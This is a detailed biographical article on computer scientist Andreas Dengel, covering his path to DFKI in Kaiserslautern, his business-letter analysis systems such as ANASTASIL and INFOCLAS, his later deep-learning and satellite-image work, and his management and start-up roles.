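# Andreas Dengel: his career in document analysis and at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence

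## Education, first jobs and entry into document analysis

Andreas Dengel is a German computer scientist who became known for programs that read scanned business documents. He is executive director of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in Kaiserslautern and heads its Smart Data and Knowledge Services research department. He is a professor of computer science at RPTU, now the university of Kaiserslautern and Landau, and also a professor at Osaka Metropolitan University in Japan.

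Most of this account of Dengel's early career comes from two sources. One is *Prof. Dr. Prof. h.c. Andreas Dengel*, a CV with dated positions that DFKI publishes. The other is a short memoir that Dengel wrote in 2012 for the newsletter of the International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR), the umbrella body of the field's national societies. The two conflict in a few places, and his publications usually show which is right.

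### What document analysis is

Kreich, Luhn and Maderlechner, researchers at Siemens, observed in *Knowledge-Based Interpretation of Scanned Business Letters* (1988) that electronic text processing had not reduced the paper that offices used for communication and storage. They cited the boom in fax machines as evidence. If offices were going to keep using paper, they needed a way to get its contents into their computers.

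A scanner does only the first part of that job. It produces a grid of black and white dots, about 1,400 by 1,750 for a page in Dengel's early experiments. The grid doesn't show where a word begins or who wrote the letter. Optical character recognition (OCR) converts the images of characters into machine-readable text, but an office still has most of the work left to do.

Document analysis turns the image of a page into structured, usable information, and OCR is one step in that process. If a supplier writes to a company about an unpaid invoice, for example, OCR turns the names, addresses, dates and paragraphs in the letter into strings of characters. A clerk can see which name is the sender's and which date is the payment deadline, and pass the letter to accounts, but a program that has only the characters cannot. Dengel and Barth (1988), in *High Level Document Analysis Guided by Geometric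 Aspects*, defined document analysis as "the problem of interpreting and labeling" the parts of a document.

Researchers in document analysis describe a page by its layout structure and its logical structure. The layout structure is how the page divides into blocks, lines and columns, and where each of them lies. The logical structure is what each block is for. Dengel (1990), in *A Step Towards Understanding Paper Documents*, listed the logical parts of a simple business letter as sender, receiver, date, subject and body; more complex letters add logos, graphics or a company's own printed matter. The hard step is working out the logical structure from the layout, because the scan contains only blocks of ink, with no labels to identify them.

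Business letters suit this approach because each part has a typical shape and typical neighbours. A small block at the upper left of a German business letter, where the envelope window falls, is very probably the recipient's address, and a program can infer this before recognizing any text. Recognition is then easier because the program can compare doubtful characters with a list of postcodes and towns instead of the whole German vocabulary.

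### Kaiserslautern, Siemens and Stuttgart

Dengel came to document analysis through an industrial laboratory. He studied computer science with a minor in economics at the University of Kaiserslautern, the RPTU's predecessor, from 1980 to 1986. From 1981 he also had student jobs in the quality assurance department of IBM's plant in Mainz. After his degree he went to Munich as a freelance employee in Siemens's research and development divisions. He recalled in the memoir that he worked there on geometric reasoning and pattern recognition.

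Dengel published his first papers the following year. He, Luhn and Ueberreiter presented *Model Based Segmentation and Hypothesis Generation for the Recognition of Printed Documents* at a conference in Cannes in November 1987. Luhn, the Siemens researcher who wrote about paper in offices in 1988, co-wrote all three of the papers on printed documents that Dengel published in 1987.

Dengel's interest in document analysis may go back to 1985. Table.Media's press profile *Andreas Dengel* (2021) starts his story that year, with "a dissertation for Siemens" about having a computer analyse scanned documents and read out the relevant content. That cannot be his doctorate, which he took in Stuttgart four years later, and in 1985 he did not yet have a first degree. The most likely explanation is a diploma thesis, which German computer science students wrote at the end of their studies and which could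 easily be mistranslated as "dissertation" in an English version of a German article. It would also explain how he came to publish on document recognition with a Siemens researcher so soon after graduating. But this is a guess. DFKI gives neither a title nor a subject for his diploma work and dates his time at Siemens from 1986, and Dengel did not mention a thesis there in his memoir.

In 1987 he moved to the University of Stuttgart as a research associate in computer science, and from 1988 he also lectured in the economics department of the Berufsakademie, a vocational academy in the same city. Dengel remembered the Stuttgart offer as a result of his first successful publications at IJCAI and ICPR, the big international conferences on artificial intelligence and pattern recognition. That order seems wrong, because the long publication list in the German version of his DFKI profile, *Prof.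 Dr. Prof. h.c. Andreas Dengel*, has no IJCAI paper before 1989 and no ICPR paper before 1992. The papers he had published by the time of the offer had appeared at other meetings.

Dengel's doctoral thesis was *Automatische visuelle Klassifikation von Dokumenten* ("automatic visual classification of documents", 1989). A library catalogue lists it as a 230-page thesis from the University of Stuttgart. DFKI's publication database and Dengel's memoir both date it to February 1989. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, an online database of doctorates and advisers, lists Gerhard Barth as his only adviser.

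Barth, Dengel's thesis supervisor, taught in Kaiserslautern until 1986, according to the CV in Austria-Forum's *Gerhard Barth*. He was a full professor in Stuttgart from 1986 to 1988, and then returned to Kaiserslautern as a professor and a director of the newly founded DFKI. Dengel made the same two moves, each about a year later. The two were already publishing together in 1987. Dengel seems to have followed his supervisor, though he never put it that way himself.

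### DFKI and a stay at Xerox PARC

DFKI was brand new when he arrived. Eleven shareholders founded it in 1988, including IBM and Siemens (his two earlier employers), AEG, Nixdorf, Philips and the Fraunhofer Society, a German applied research organisation. It is a non-profit limited company (GmbH), which DFKI describes as a public-private partnership. Early project funding came from the federal research ministry, the shareholders and other industrial contracts. DFKI had two sites, Kaiserslautern and Saarbrücken, and planned to grow to about 100 researchers; Barth's CV gives a figure of about 200 under his directorship. DFKI's *Company Profile* now lists about 960 staff, plus 600 graduate students, and further sites in Bremen, Lower Saxony and Darmstadt. Companies, the federal government, four German states and several universities have seats on its supervisory board.

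Several of the founding companies sold computers to offices. That probably helped a research programme on business letters find a home there.

Dengel began at DFKI in 1989 as assistant to the managing director. In 1990 Barth signed, as director, DFKI's description of itself, so Dengel was almost certainly assisting his own former supervisor. Dengel became a project manager that year. In 1991 he was a guest scientist at Xerox PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, and in 1992 he took over DFKI's "Office Automation" research department. Barth left for Daimler-Benz the same year. Document analysis had been one of Barth's subjects in Kaiserslautern, so Dengel may have taken over part of Barth's field along with the department. In 1993 the university made Dengel a professor and he became a scientific director at DFKI.

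The CV's earlier date for Dengel's start at DFKI is right, although he wrote in his 2012 memoir that he started there when he came back from PARC, which would mean 1991 or later. DFKI published his research report on understanding paper documents in June 1990, with its Kaiserslautern address on the cover, and his publication list includes a 1989 piece about DFKI's prospects. The memoir makes better sense as a recollection of when he began to lead people, because in the same sentence he wrote that he set up his own small group, which fits the department he took over in 1992.

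### Organising the field

While he was changing jobs, Dengel was also getting to know the few people who worked on the same problem elsewhere. By his account it began in the Boston area in March 1989, when he met the pattern recognition researcher Horst Bunke and heard about a workshop planned for the following year. (He may have been a year out. Dengel and Barth (1988), in *Document Description and Analysis by Cuts*, contributed to a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in March 1988. Then again, he had a paper at a conference in Florida at the end of March 1989, so a stop in Boston on that trip is perfectly possible.)

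The workshop was SSPR 90, an IAPR meeting on syntactic and structural pattern recognition, which describes a pattern by its parts and the relations among them. Henry Baird and Larry O'Gorman organised it in Murray Hill, New Jersey, from 13 to 15 June 1990, to bring together everyone who worked on document analysis. Dengel contributed a paper on text recognition that starts from an expectation of what a block contains (Dengel 1990, in *Document Image Analysis*). He later called the workshop "a kind of key event" for him because he met the senior researchers there who were planning a conference series of their own.

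That series was the International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition (ICDAR), which became the field's main meeting. Before it existed, document researchers had to present at general conferences on pattern recognition, artificial intelligence or office systems, as Dengel's list of papers from the 1980s illustrates. To his surprise, the organisers invited him onto the programme committee, which reviews submitted papers and decides which to accept, for the first ICDAR in Saint-Malo, France, in 1991. He had finished his doctorate two years earlier. As of 2012, he had served on the committee of every ICDAR since.

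Kazuhiko Yamamoto and Yasuaki Nakano asked him to give a keynote at the second ICDAR, in 1993. It was the first of three keynotes he gave at the conference up to 2012. His publication list has two papers from the 1993 meeting. The one on the role of document analysis in multimedia information systems is probably the text of his keynote, since it has the breadth of one.

Dengel then founded the IAPR workshop series on Document Analysis Systems (DAS) with Baird and Larry Spitz. They took the basic idea from SSPR 90 but had a different purpose. Companies had begun to ask for products that could process documents, and the founders wanted a place to discuss that demand and the systems that might meet it. The first DAS took place in Kaiserslautern from 18 to 20 October 1994, and Dengel and Spitz edited the proceedings. The workshop has normally met every two years since. The 2004 workshop in Florence,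 which Dengel chaired with Simone Marinai, was the first with more than a hundred participants. When Spitz retired in 2006, Dengel succeeded him as spokesman of the steering committee.

Dengel and Jürgen Schürmann, a pioneer of character recognition, hosted ICDAR in Ulm, Germany, in 1997. Dengel was programme chair, responsible for selecting the papers, and also shared a new prize for young researchers there. During the conference he and his colleagues began to discuss a journal, and Springer published the first issues of the *International Journal on Document Analysis and Recognition* (IJDAR) in 1998. Dengel was one of its editors from the beginning. A journal gave authors more room than a conference to set out a method in full, and they had no annual deadline to meet.

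The last of these bodies, the ICDAR advisory board, grew out of the Seattle conference of September 2001. The attacks of 11 September happened during the conference and overshadowed it, but according to Dengel, it also showed that an event of this size needed continuous monitoring and someone to advise the next organisers. The board consists of the chairs of two IAPR technical committees and one or two senior researchers. Dengel wrote that he was elected to it. *Prof. Dr. Andreas Dengel*, a page from the Kaiserslautern university project DASMOD, describes him as appointed rather than elected, but confirms the year as 2001. He noted that by 2012 nobody had served on the board longer.

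## How his document-reading systems worked and what followed them

### Cutting a page into labelled rectangles

In the late 1980s Dengel and Barth identified the parts of a letter by dividing up the page before reading any of its words. A printed page is mostly rectangular blocks with white space between them, so a program can draw a straight line across the page without touching any print, do the same within each piece, and repeat this until every block has its own rectangle. They presented the method in March 1988. In a journal article that December, they gave efficiency as the reason for it. OCR was already very reliable, they wrote, but running it without knowing what to expect could waste a great deal of time.

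Cutting pages this way was an older idea. *Hierarchical Representation of Optically Scanned Documents* (Nagy and Seth, 1984) had proposed a scheme for storing the spatial structure of a scanned page, and George Nagy's version became known as the X-Y tree. The whole page is the root, the first strips are the branches, and the smallest blocks are the leaves. Dengel credited Nagy in 1990 and again in his IAPR memoir. The goal of labelling was older too, since Nagy and Seth had wanted their scheme to help a computer label text, figures and captions.

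Dengel and Barth's main addition was the "geometric tree", which describes many business letter layouts at once, whereas an X-Y tree describes a single page. Its root stands for any letter, each step down adds cuts and labels, and each of its roughly 41 end points is a complete letter layout. They also added statistics on what the sender and recipient sections of a letter normally look like, so that the program could check its guesses.

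Dengel and Barth (1989) combined the two in a working system, *ANASTASIL* ("Analysis System to Interpret Areas in Single-sided Letters"). Dengel described its steps in the 1990 research report.

First the program straightens the page, because even a slight tilt can leave no clear path for a cut. It measures the distance from the edge of the scan to the first black dot in each row, fits straight lines to the left margins of the text, and takes the dominant angle as the tilt. This took about 0.8 seconds for an image of 2.5 million dots, about three times faster than one rival method and ten times faster than another. Next it counts the black dots in each row. Lines of text produce peaks in the counts with white gaps between them, while a picture produces fairly even counts.

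Then the program compares the page with the geometric tree. At each step it tries the possible layouts below its current position, scores them, and adds them to a list. It continues from the best-scoring entry on the list, even if that means switching branches. It stops when it reaches an end point and every area has a label.

### A constructed example

The table describes an invented one-page letter, with positions given as fractions of the page's width (from the left) and height (from the top). The program receives only the first three columns and has to work out the last.

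| What is on the page | Across | Down | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large print | 0.10–0.90 | 0.03–0.10 | Sender |
| Six short lines | 0.10–0.40 | 0.22–0.33 | Recipient |
| One very short line | 0.70–0.90 | 0.24–0.26 | Date |
| One line | 0.10–0.55 | 0.36–0.38 | Subject |
| Paragraphs | 0.10–0.90 | 0.42–0.88 | Body |

Suppose that one of the known layouts has three horizontal cuts, at 0.13, 0.30 and 0.40, and a vertical cut at 0.55 through the second strip. In a notation close to Dengel's, with H for horizontal and V for vertical, the tree is:

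```
(H 0.13 0.30 0.40
   sender
   (V 0.55  recipient  date)
   subject
   body)
```

Three of the cuts fall in white space. The one at 0.30 runs through the six short lines, so the program moves it to the nearest free position, 0.335, and lowers its score according to the distance moved. The score is (1 − *d*²)(1 − *d*)ⁿ, where *d* is the distance moved as a share of the distance from the expected position to the edge of the area. Here *d* is 0.035 / 0.70, or 0.05. The exponent *n* is higher for document types with a more standard layout. The cut scores 0.998 with *n* = 0 and 0.86 with *n* = 3. Long cuts count for more than short ones in the total.

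The program has now tentatively identified the six short lines as the recipient from the layout, and it tests this label against statistics. Dengel's team had measured a few hundred business letters and turned the results into about 71 packages of rules. For a recipient, a block that starts between a seventh and a quarter of the way down the page counts 0.90 in favour, and one whose left edge lies in the left quarter counts 0.98. The program combines two pieces of evidence *a* and *b* as *a* + *b* − *ab*, which here gives 0.998. It combines evidence against the label separately in the same way. If *B* is the combined evidence for the label and *D* the combined evidence against it, the final score is *B*(1 − *D*) / (1 − *BD*).

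Under this formula, a block can score high even when some evidence counts strongly against it. If the address had only three lines, the rules would count 0.95 against it, but the two favourable rules alone would still give the block a score of 0.96. Four more favourable rules (on its width, letter size, alignment and number of blocks) would raise the score above 0.9999. The arithmetic assumes that the features are independent, but in real letters many of them occur together, so the program counts some of the same evidence several times. The geometric tree partly compensates for this by limiting where the program looks for a recipient.

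The method cannot divide some layouts. One example is a letter with a letterhead at the top left, a column of branch addresses down the right side, bank details along the bottom right, and a printed strip running up the left side from the bottom of the page, with the message in the middle. A horizontal line below the letterhead hits the branch addresses. A vertical line beside the branch addresses hits the bank details, a horizontal line above the bank details hits the strip, and a vertical line beside the strip hits the letterhead. Every block is a rectangle, but no straight line can make the first cut across the page without hitting one. Tables also cause trouble because ruled lines can fill the white space that the cuts depend on. Cesarini, Gori and colleagues later adapted Nagy's tree to pages with tables in *Structured Document Segmentation and Representation by the Modified X-Y tree*.

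If the program mistakenly split the address on an ordinary letter into separate lines, the error did no harm, because those lines still lay inside the rectangle marked "recipient". A system that labelled each block separately would have had to recover from the error. Users could also add a new layout by drawing its cuts and labels in a graphics editor.

It is not known how often ANASTASIL labelled a letter correctly. Dengel's 1990 report has pictures of successfully labelled letters but no recognition rate. The abstracts of the December 1988 and 1989 papers both describe the results as "very encouraging", in nearly identical sentences.

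### From labels to words

To read a block that it had labelled, ANASTASIL traced the outline of each character and reduced it to a code of only four directions (up, down, left and right). The code was largely independent of type size and style, but it lost so much detail that the letters *o*, *O*, *D* and *B* and the figure 8 all fell into one class. ANASTASIL then used a dictionary for that type of block to determine which of the possible spellings was a real word.

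*ΠODA* (Dengel, Bleisinger and colleagues, 1992) kept the geometric tree and rebuilt much of the rest. The new system wrote its results in the Office Document Architecture (ODA), an international standard for exchanging office documents between different computers, so the same software could process paper and electronic letters. The team also re-measured the parts of a letter on about 190 examples. If labelling failed, the program divided up the image again.

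They tried two ways of using the dictionary. One compared every possible reading with every entry, which handled errors well but took about six hours to read 300 words with an 8,000-word dictionary. The other worked from left to right and ruled out entries that no longer fitted. It was much faster, but if the program misread the first letter of "Ocean", for example, it could never recover the word. The team chose the faster method and accepted that some words would go unrecognised.

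### Sorting the office mail

An office needs to know a letter's purpose as well as its sender and date. *Document Highlighting* (Hoch and Dengel, 1993) described INFOCLAS, a program that sorted German business letters into orders, offers, inquiries, confirmations and advertisements. Rainer Hoch was the paper's first author, and Stefan Dittrich wrote most of the software.

INFOCLAS mainly analyzed the subject line and the body, which contained the free text. It reduced each word to its stem, dropped articles, prepositions and other grammatical words, and gave more weight to words that were frequent in the letter but rare in others. It then compared the remaining words with lists of typical words for each type of letter. The team also tried a more elaborate weighting, which made almost no difference to the results but took over 22 seconds per word, compared with less than a tenth of a second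 for the simpler ones.

Of the early systems, INFOCLAS has the clearest figures. It put 51 of 61 letters in the right class and was nearly right on another 9, typically because the letter had more than one purpose. But the team had drawn up the word lists using letters from the same collection, so that result overstates how well the program would do on new letters. On 12 fresh letters, it got 9 right and 2 nearly right. With so small a sample, 9 right is compatible with a true rate anywhere from just under half to about nine in ten. Hoch and Dengel acknowledged that they needed a larger test.

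OfficeMAID was an attempt to turn these parts into a complete mail room. Dengel, Bleisinger and colleagues described it in *OfficeMAID* (1995), published in the book from the first DAS workshop, held in 1994. MAID stands for mail analysis, interpretation and delivery. The system recognised an incoming document's layout and text, worked out what kind of message it was, and passed it to the person or program that should deal with it.

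The department could try this on documents from the University of Kaiserslautern. Baumann, Malburg and colleagues (1995) reported in *Document Analysis at DFKI* that the university's purchasing department had scanned its incoming documents every day since October 1994. The collection had reached about 1,400 documents, including order confirmations, delivery notes and invoices. Many were several pages long, and the important information was often in tables, which made them much harder to analyze than the single-page letters ANASTASIL handled.

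Purchasing documents also follow a sequence. If the university orders ten chairs, a delivery note and then an invoice for ten chairs should follow. A program with access to the list of open orders can use it to infer what an incoming page is likely to contain, and can file the page with the earlier papers on the same purchase. This extended the idea behind ANASTASIL, because the program now used the office's own records as well as the layout of the page.

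By 1997 the prototype accepted paper, fax and e-mail. Baumann, Ben Hadj Ali and colleagues presented it in *Message Extraction from Printed Documents* (1997) as proof that the department's concepts were feasible. Stephan Baumann was the first author of both that paper and the 1995 overview, so others in the department were clearly leading much of the work by then. Dengel gave the work a broader purpose in *Bridging the Media Gap from the Gutenberg World to Electronic Document Management* (1997), where he argued that recipients, not only senders, should be able to decide what information reaches them.

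The department also used logical structure in its PASCAL 2000 project, which turned printed pages into hypertext that blind people could navigate by part instead of hearing from top to bottom. A blind user began testing the first prototype as soon as it was finished and suggested changes.

### Learning layouts, finding tables and handling bulk mail

Someone had to draw every layout that ANASTASIL used. From 1993, Dengel worked on having the computer build the geometric tree itself. In the version that he and Frank Dubiel presented at ICDAR in 1995, the program grouped example letters with similar structures, arranged the groups in a hierarchy, and used the hierarchy to label new letters. Experts now had to supply examples instead of describing layouts. Almost all document systems today also learn from examples, although their learning methods are completely different.

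Tables needed another approach. Thomas Kieninger and Dengel's T-Recs (1998) started from a single word and grouped it with every word on the lines directly above and below that overlapped it horizontally, then repeated the search from each added word. In an ordinary paragraph, the words are staggered like bricks, so the group spreads over the whole paragraph. In a price list, "chair", "desk" and "lamp" sit above one another, and the gap before the prices stops the group from spreading sideways. T-Recs can therefore identify the column as one block without ruled lines or a preset gap width.

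The same rule produced typical errors. A heading that spanned two columns joined them, and the words of an isolated line stayed separate because they had no neighbours above or below. T-Recs needed extra steps to correct both errors.

ANASTASIL ignored the text until it had labelled the page. *Document Structure Analysis Based on Layout and Textual Features* (Klink, Dengel and Kieninger, 2000) introduced rules that could use a block's position and its words together, and that could match approximately instead of being simply true or false. This change is sensible once OCR takes few resources, because the word "Invoice" at the top of a page is better evidence than any measurement of the block that contains it.

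In 2002, Dengel and Bertin Klein described smartFIX, a system from a DFKI spin-off company for organisations that received tens of thousands of printed documents a day. It had to handle everything from fixed forms to letters in any format. Their main examples were medical bills and prescriptions. A program can check its reading of a medical bill by testing whether the individual charges add up to the total, and it can send doubtful entries to a person. For a company that pays out money based on the results, these checks matter more than a slightly better recognition rate.

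### Eye tracking, deep networks and satellite images

Dengel then expanded his work from how computers read to how people read. Text 2.0, which Ralf Biedert developed with Dengel and others, connected a web page to a device that followed the reader's eyes. The page could, for example, offer a translation when the reader hesitated at a word. According to DFKI, Google invited Dengel to its 2010 Zeitgeist conference in London with Text 2.0 as one of the year's four technological highlights. The computer science bibliography dblp lists several papers on eye tracking that he co-wrote in 2024 and 2025.

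From about 2015 his group replaced many of its hand-written rules with deep neural networks, which learn their own features from large numbers of labelled images. Sebastian Schreiber was first author of DeepDeSRT (2017), a system that found tables in page images and divided them into rows and columns. T-Recs had tackled much the same problem nineteen years earlier with a rule that can be stated in one sentence. On a public set of test documents from 2013, DeepDeSRT scored about 97% for finding the tables and 91% for identifying their structure. These scores combine how many of the tables or their parts the system found with how many of its finds were correct.

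The best-known dataset from this period is EuroSAT, which consists of 27,000 labelled satellite images of Europe in ten classes, such as forest, river, industrial buildings and annual crops. Patrick Helber led the work, with Benjamin Bischke, Dengel and Damian Borth as co-authors. In the version of the paper published in 2019, their best network classified 98.57% of the test images correctly. Satellite images are very different from business letters, but the task is related because it also involves deciding what a patch of an image is from its appearance.

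Dengel's recent document papers are mostly about whether people can trust such networks. DocXclassifier (2024) presents a document classifier meant to be interpretable. DP-DocLDM (2025) generates artificial document images under a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Saifullah Saifullah was first author of both. DocForgeNet (2025), with Nauman Riaz as first author, checks scanned documents for forgeries. Sheraz Ahmed is a co-author of all three.

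### How computers read documents now

In 2025 and 2026, a user can give a general-purpose AI model a picture of a letter and ask who sent it, what it is about and when the money is due. The model doesn't need a list of known letter layouts or a dictionary of recipients. It was trained on a very large number of pages, and it can often handle the pinwheel layout, which no sequence of cuts can describe. These models have no direct successor to the geometric tree and its hand-measured rules.

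Some specialised systems still analyse a page's layout before reading its text. MinerU2.5, a document reader released in 2025, first finds the parts of a page in a reduced image, then reads each part at full resolution. PaddleOCR-VL, from the same year, also has a separate layout stage. The reason is much the same as the one Dengel and Barth gave in 1988, that reading takes the most computation, so a program should locate the text before it starts reading. Other systems go straight from the image to the text, so a separate layout stage is no longer necessary.

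Dengel's programs used a dictionary of likely recipients to decide between doubtful characters. Current models also rely on expectations about the text, but more general ones, drawn from what they have learned about language. Both can return a word that differs from the one printed. In 1992, if a name was missing from the dictionary, ΠODA could return other names that began with the same letters. A modern model may write a plausible word that isn't on the page where the print is unclear.

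## Professor, department head and site director in Kaiserslautern

### A chair and a research department

Since 1993 Dengel has had two jobs in Kaiserslautern, as a university professor and as head of a research department at DFKI. The jobs complement each other because the university can award doctorates, which a company like DFKI cannot, while DFKI has the industrial contracts and most of the projects. A doctoral student can earn a salary on a DFKI project and submit the results to the university as a thesis.

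Most of the research happens at DFKI. According to the German version of his DFKI profile, 29 doctoral students work at his chair, which has four projects. One is about planning living spaces for ageing baby boomers, and another uses satellite images to detect and predict the growth of slums. At DFKI, he had almost 50 projects in 2018, with about 9 million euros of outside funding for that year.

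The university appointed Dengel at grade C3 in 1993, promoted him to C4 in 1997 and moved him to W3 in 2013. On the old German pay scale for professors, C4 was the top grade, one step above C3. W3 is the top grade on the replacement scale, so the 2013 move was more a change of pay scale than a promotion.

His chair offers lectures on machine learning, AI in molecular biology, image generation and mining the social web. Dengel also founded MIND, a graduate school in the computer science department where companies fund scholarships for about 20 students. He started joint master's programmes in AI with Kyushu University and Osaka Metropolitan University. DFKI credits him with supervising more than 500 theses, including bachelor's and master's theses.

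According to the same profile, he has raised more than 100 million euros in third-party funding, which is money from outside sponsors for particular projects. The figure comes from his employer, but it is plausible because it averages about 3 million euros a year since 1993, and his department had three times that in 2018. It is best read as the department's total, since one person could not win and carry out 50 projects alone.

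### From office automation to company memory

By 2006, according to the DASMOD project, Dengel's "Office Automation" department had become "Knowledge Management". He also led a "Knowledge-Based System Group" at the university. The department is now called Smart Data and Knowledge Services, and the university group is now the Chair for Artificial Intelligence.

The work changed along with the names. Even after programs could extract information from letters reasonably well, companies still struggled to find the right piece of information among everything they had stored. Knowledge management was an attempt to solve that problem.

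Document analysis is now a small part of the department's work. *Smart Data & Knowledge Services*, DFKI's overview of the department, lists it as one application of pattern recognition, alongside medicine, the car industry, industrial plant maintenance and online communities. Pattern recognition is itself one of five topic fields. A second field develops shared vocabularies so that different computer systems interpret the information they exchange in the same way. A third covers generative AI and ways to make AI systems transparent, and a fourth uses sensors to measure how people learn, so that teaching material can adapt to them.

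The fifth field, knowledge work, is the closest to the old office research. Its main tools are the Semantic Desktop, for one person's information, and CoMem, a "corporate memory" for a whole company. An ordinary computer keeps an e-mail, a contract and a calendar entry in three different programs and doesn't record that all three concern the same customer. A semantic desktop stores these connections as well as the files, so someone who opens the customer's e-mail can see the contract and the date of the next meeting without searching. A corporate memory makes the connections available to colleagues, who may not know that the contract exists.

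Such a system is of little use until it contains many connections, and few people want to spend weeks entering them by hand. Dengel and three colleagues worked on this problem in a 2023 paper about starting up a personal assistant by mining the contexts of a user's past work. Later, the memory fills up with finished projects and outdated versions. From 2017 to 2024, the German Research Foundation (DFG) funded ManagedForgetting, Dengel's project on how to build forgetting into company memories.

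### Harvest forecasts and deleted files

One of the department's current projects, the Yield Consortium, forecasts harvests months in advance. It continues the satellite work that produced EuroSAT, and Dengel's co-authors on the project's 2023 papers included two of the EuroSAT researchers, Patrick Helber and Benjamin Bischke. *AI as a Transformer*, a DFKI magazine issue from November 2025, describes how the project works.

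The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the Earth's land surface every five days. Their cameras record several bands of light, including some that people cannot see, and a field reflects these bands differently as its crop grows. The program combines this series of images with weather data, soil maps, the shape of the terrain and records of past crops. It first identifies the crop and then estimates the yield. Harvesting machines can measure how much they bring in, so the researchers can compare the forecasts with actual yields. The 2023 papers include predictions for parts of fields as well as for whole fields.

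The partners are BASF Digital Farming, the tractor maker John Deere and the reinsurer Munich Re. All three can use a forecast, which helps farmers decide where fertiliser is worth the money and helps insurers anticipate a bad harvest.

DFKI reports an accuracy of over 90% for wheat in the United States and calls this almost perfect agreement with the actual yield. That description may be too generous. DFKI does not define accuracy here. If it means that forecasts were typically within 10% of the harvest, their value depends on how much harvests vary. Where yields rarely differ from the average by more than 10%, a farmer could do as well by predicting the average every year. Comparing DFKI's forecasts with that simple one would be more informative than the percentage.

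Carve-DL, a project of the department's generative AI group under Tobias Wirth, recovers deleted files for criminal investigators. Deleting a file often leaves its contents on the disk and removes only the record of where they are. If the file was stored in scattered pieces, an investigator may have thousands of fragments without knowing which belong together. Carve-DL first identifies what type of file each fragment came from. It then groups fragments that probably belong to the same file, puts them in order and checks the result.

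The group developed Carve-DL, a program for recovering deleted pictures, with the Federal Criminal Police Office and its counterpart in Rhineland-Palatinate. DFKI says the program puts 95% of reconstructed image fragments in the right order. That percentage covers only the fragments the program reconstructed, so the share of all deleted pictures it can recover could be much lower.

### Running the site

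Dengel joined DFKI's executive board in 2004, became head of the Kaiserslautern site in 2008 and has had the title of executive director since 2020. His CV lists the last two posts as current, which suggests that he received a new title in 2020 for much the same job.

Dengel directs DFKI's Kaiserslautern site, not DFKI as a whole, although the German version of his profile calls him "Geschäftsführender Direktor des DFKI" (executive director of DFKI) without mentioning the site. The chief executive is Antonio Krüger, a specialist in human-machine interaction from Saarbrücken. The supervisory board appointed him on 7 November 2019, after his predecessor Jana Koehler gave up the post to run a research department (DFKI, 2019). Krüger shares top management with the chief financial officer, Helmut Ditzer, who oversees project finances and administration, according to the German science news service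 idw.

DFKI's *Managing Directors & Management Board* lists four executive directors, one each for Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen and Lower Saxony. DFKI uses the same job description for every site, saying that an executive director represents the site's interests inside and outside the company and sits on the executive board. Dengel therefore has a say in company decisions, but the description does not mention any he can make alone. In the German parliament's lobbying register, the *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) lists only Krüger and Ditzer as DFKI's legal representatives. Dengel and the other three executive directors are among the seven people who lobby for DFKI. Lobbying took the seven of them the equivalent of a tenth of one full-time job in 2025.

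Besides Dengel's own department, the Kaiserslautern site includes these:

| Department | Head |
|---|---|
| Augmented Vision | Didier Stricker |
| Data Science and its Applications | Sebastian Vollmer |
| Embedded Intelligence | Paul Lukowicz |
| Innovative Factory Systems | Martin Ruskowski |
| Intelligent Networks | Hans Schotten |

DFKI also groups its branch office at the University of Trier with Kaiserslautern.

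DFKI publishes its staff numbers and accounts for all sites together. Its *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025* lists a total output of 93.8 million euros for 2025, down from 96.2 million the year before. The company spent 72.1 million of that on staff and finished the year with a surplus of about 48,000 euros, after a loss of about 331,000 in 2024.

According to the lobbying register, the state of Rhineland-Palatinate gave DFKI about 3.1 million euros for AI research in Kaiserslautern in 2025, roughly a third of the outside funding that Dengel's department alone had in 2018. DFKI has no basic institutional funding, so even the state's money depends on a project application. The departments have to keep finding sponsors to pay their researchers, so Dengel's external work matters more than it would at a university with a fixed budget.

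DFKI's web pages still listed him as executive director in August 2026, with no sign of a successor.

### Companies

Dengel's first company was Insiders, the DFKI spin-off behind smartFIX, the bulk-mail system described earlier. He wrote in his 2012 memoir that it was founded in 1999. According to his CV, however, he was managing partner of Insiders Wissensbasierte Systeme GmbH from 1998 and moved to a second company, Insiders Information Management GmbH, in 1999. He probably meant the second company in the memoir. It became Insiders Technologies in 2001, the year he left its management.

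For three years Dengel was a managing partner of Insiders, owning part of the company and running it, while also working as a professor and scientific director. Since 2002 he has worked as a freelance consultant on technology strategy and knowledge management. Insiders continued without him and was still selling document-processing software from Kaiserslautern in the 2020s.

He managed a company again from 2013 to 2016, as managing partner of digipen technologies. In 2015 a product called digisign, apparently digipen's judging by the name and date, won an innovation award at CeBIT, then a large computer trade fair in Hanover. He is also associated with b4value.net, a Kaiserslautern start-up for electronic invoicing. He probably helped to start it without managing it, since his CV lists no post there.

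DFKI describes him as the founder, initiator or mentor of "many successful start-up companies", three of which won prizes. But start-up prizes usually reward early-stage ideas, and his profile gives no sales figures, staff numbers or later owners for any of them. The strongest evidence of success is that one of the companies, Insiders, has lasted.

A more recent DFKI spin-off, intelligentX, works with Dengel's team on biomedical data. Together they have built networks with hundreds of millions of links between genes, proteins, drugs and diseases. For example, if a drug acts on a protein that also plays a part in a second disease, a program can follow the two links and suggest testing the drug against that disease. In the November 2025 magazine, Dengel gave this search for new uses of approved drugs as an example of socially useful AI.

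### Industrial and government partners

Dengel founded DFKI's Competence Center for Deep Learning and still heads it. In 2016, when his group had only recently turned to deep networks, the chip maker NVIDIA gave the center an award under its NVAIL programme for AI laboratories. According to DFKI, the center was one of eight recipients worldwide and the only one in Germany. NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to support such laboratories, because they train their networks on its chips. Google is another sponsor, and DFKI announced in 2024 that Google would fund four new research projects.

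Sartorius, which makes equipment for laboratories and drug production, set up the Sartorius AI Lab with DFKI in Kaiserslautern in 2019 to develop AI for its products. The lab is one of DFKI's "transfer labs", where a partner's employees join the research teams and both sides test prototypes on the partner's data in a protected environment. This arrangement gives the company software made for its own problem and the researchers data they could not easily obtain otherwise.

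Sartorius is also a DFKI shareholder. Its chief technology officer, Oscar-Werner Reif, joined DFKI's supervisory board in 2020 and became its chairman on 20 November 2025 (DFKI, 2025). Krüger, DFKI's chief executive, praised the laboratory's results on that occasion. DFKI was designed to give companies this kind of influence, but it meant that Krüger was praising his new chairman's project.

The federal government chose Kaiserslautern as the site of one of two AI centres for smaller companies under its MISSION KI initiative. In its announcement of the centre, *MISSION KI*, DFKI promised founders and established firms access to its research and to environments for testing their applications.

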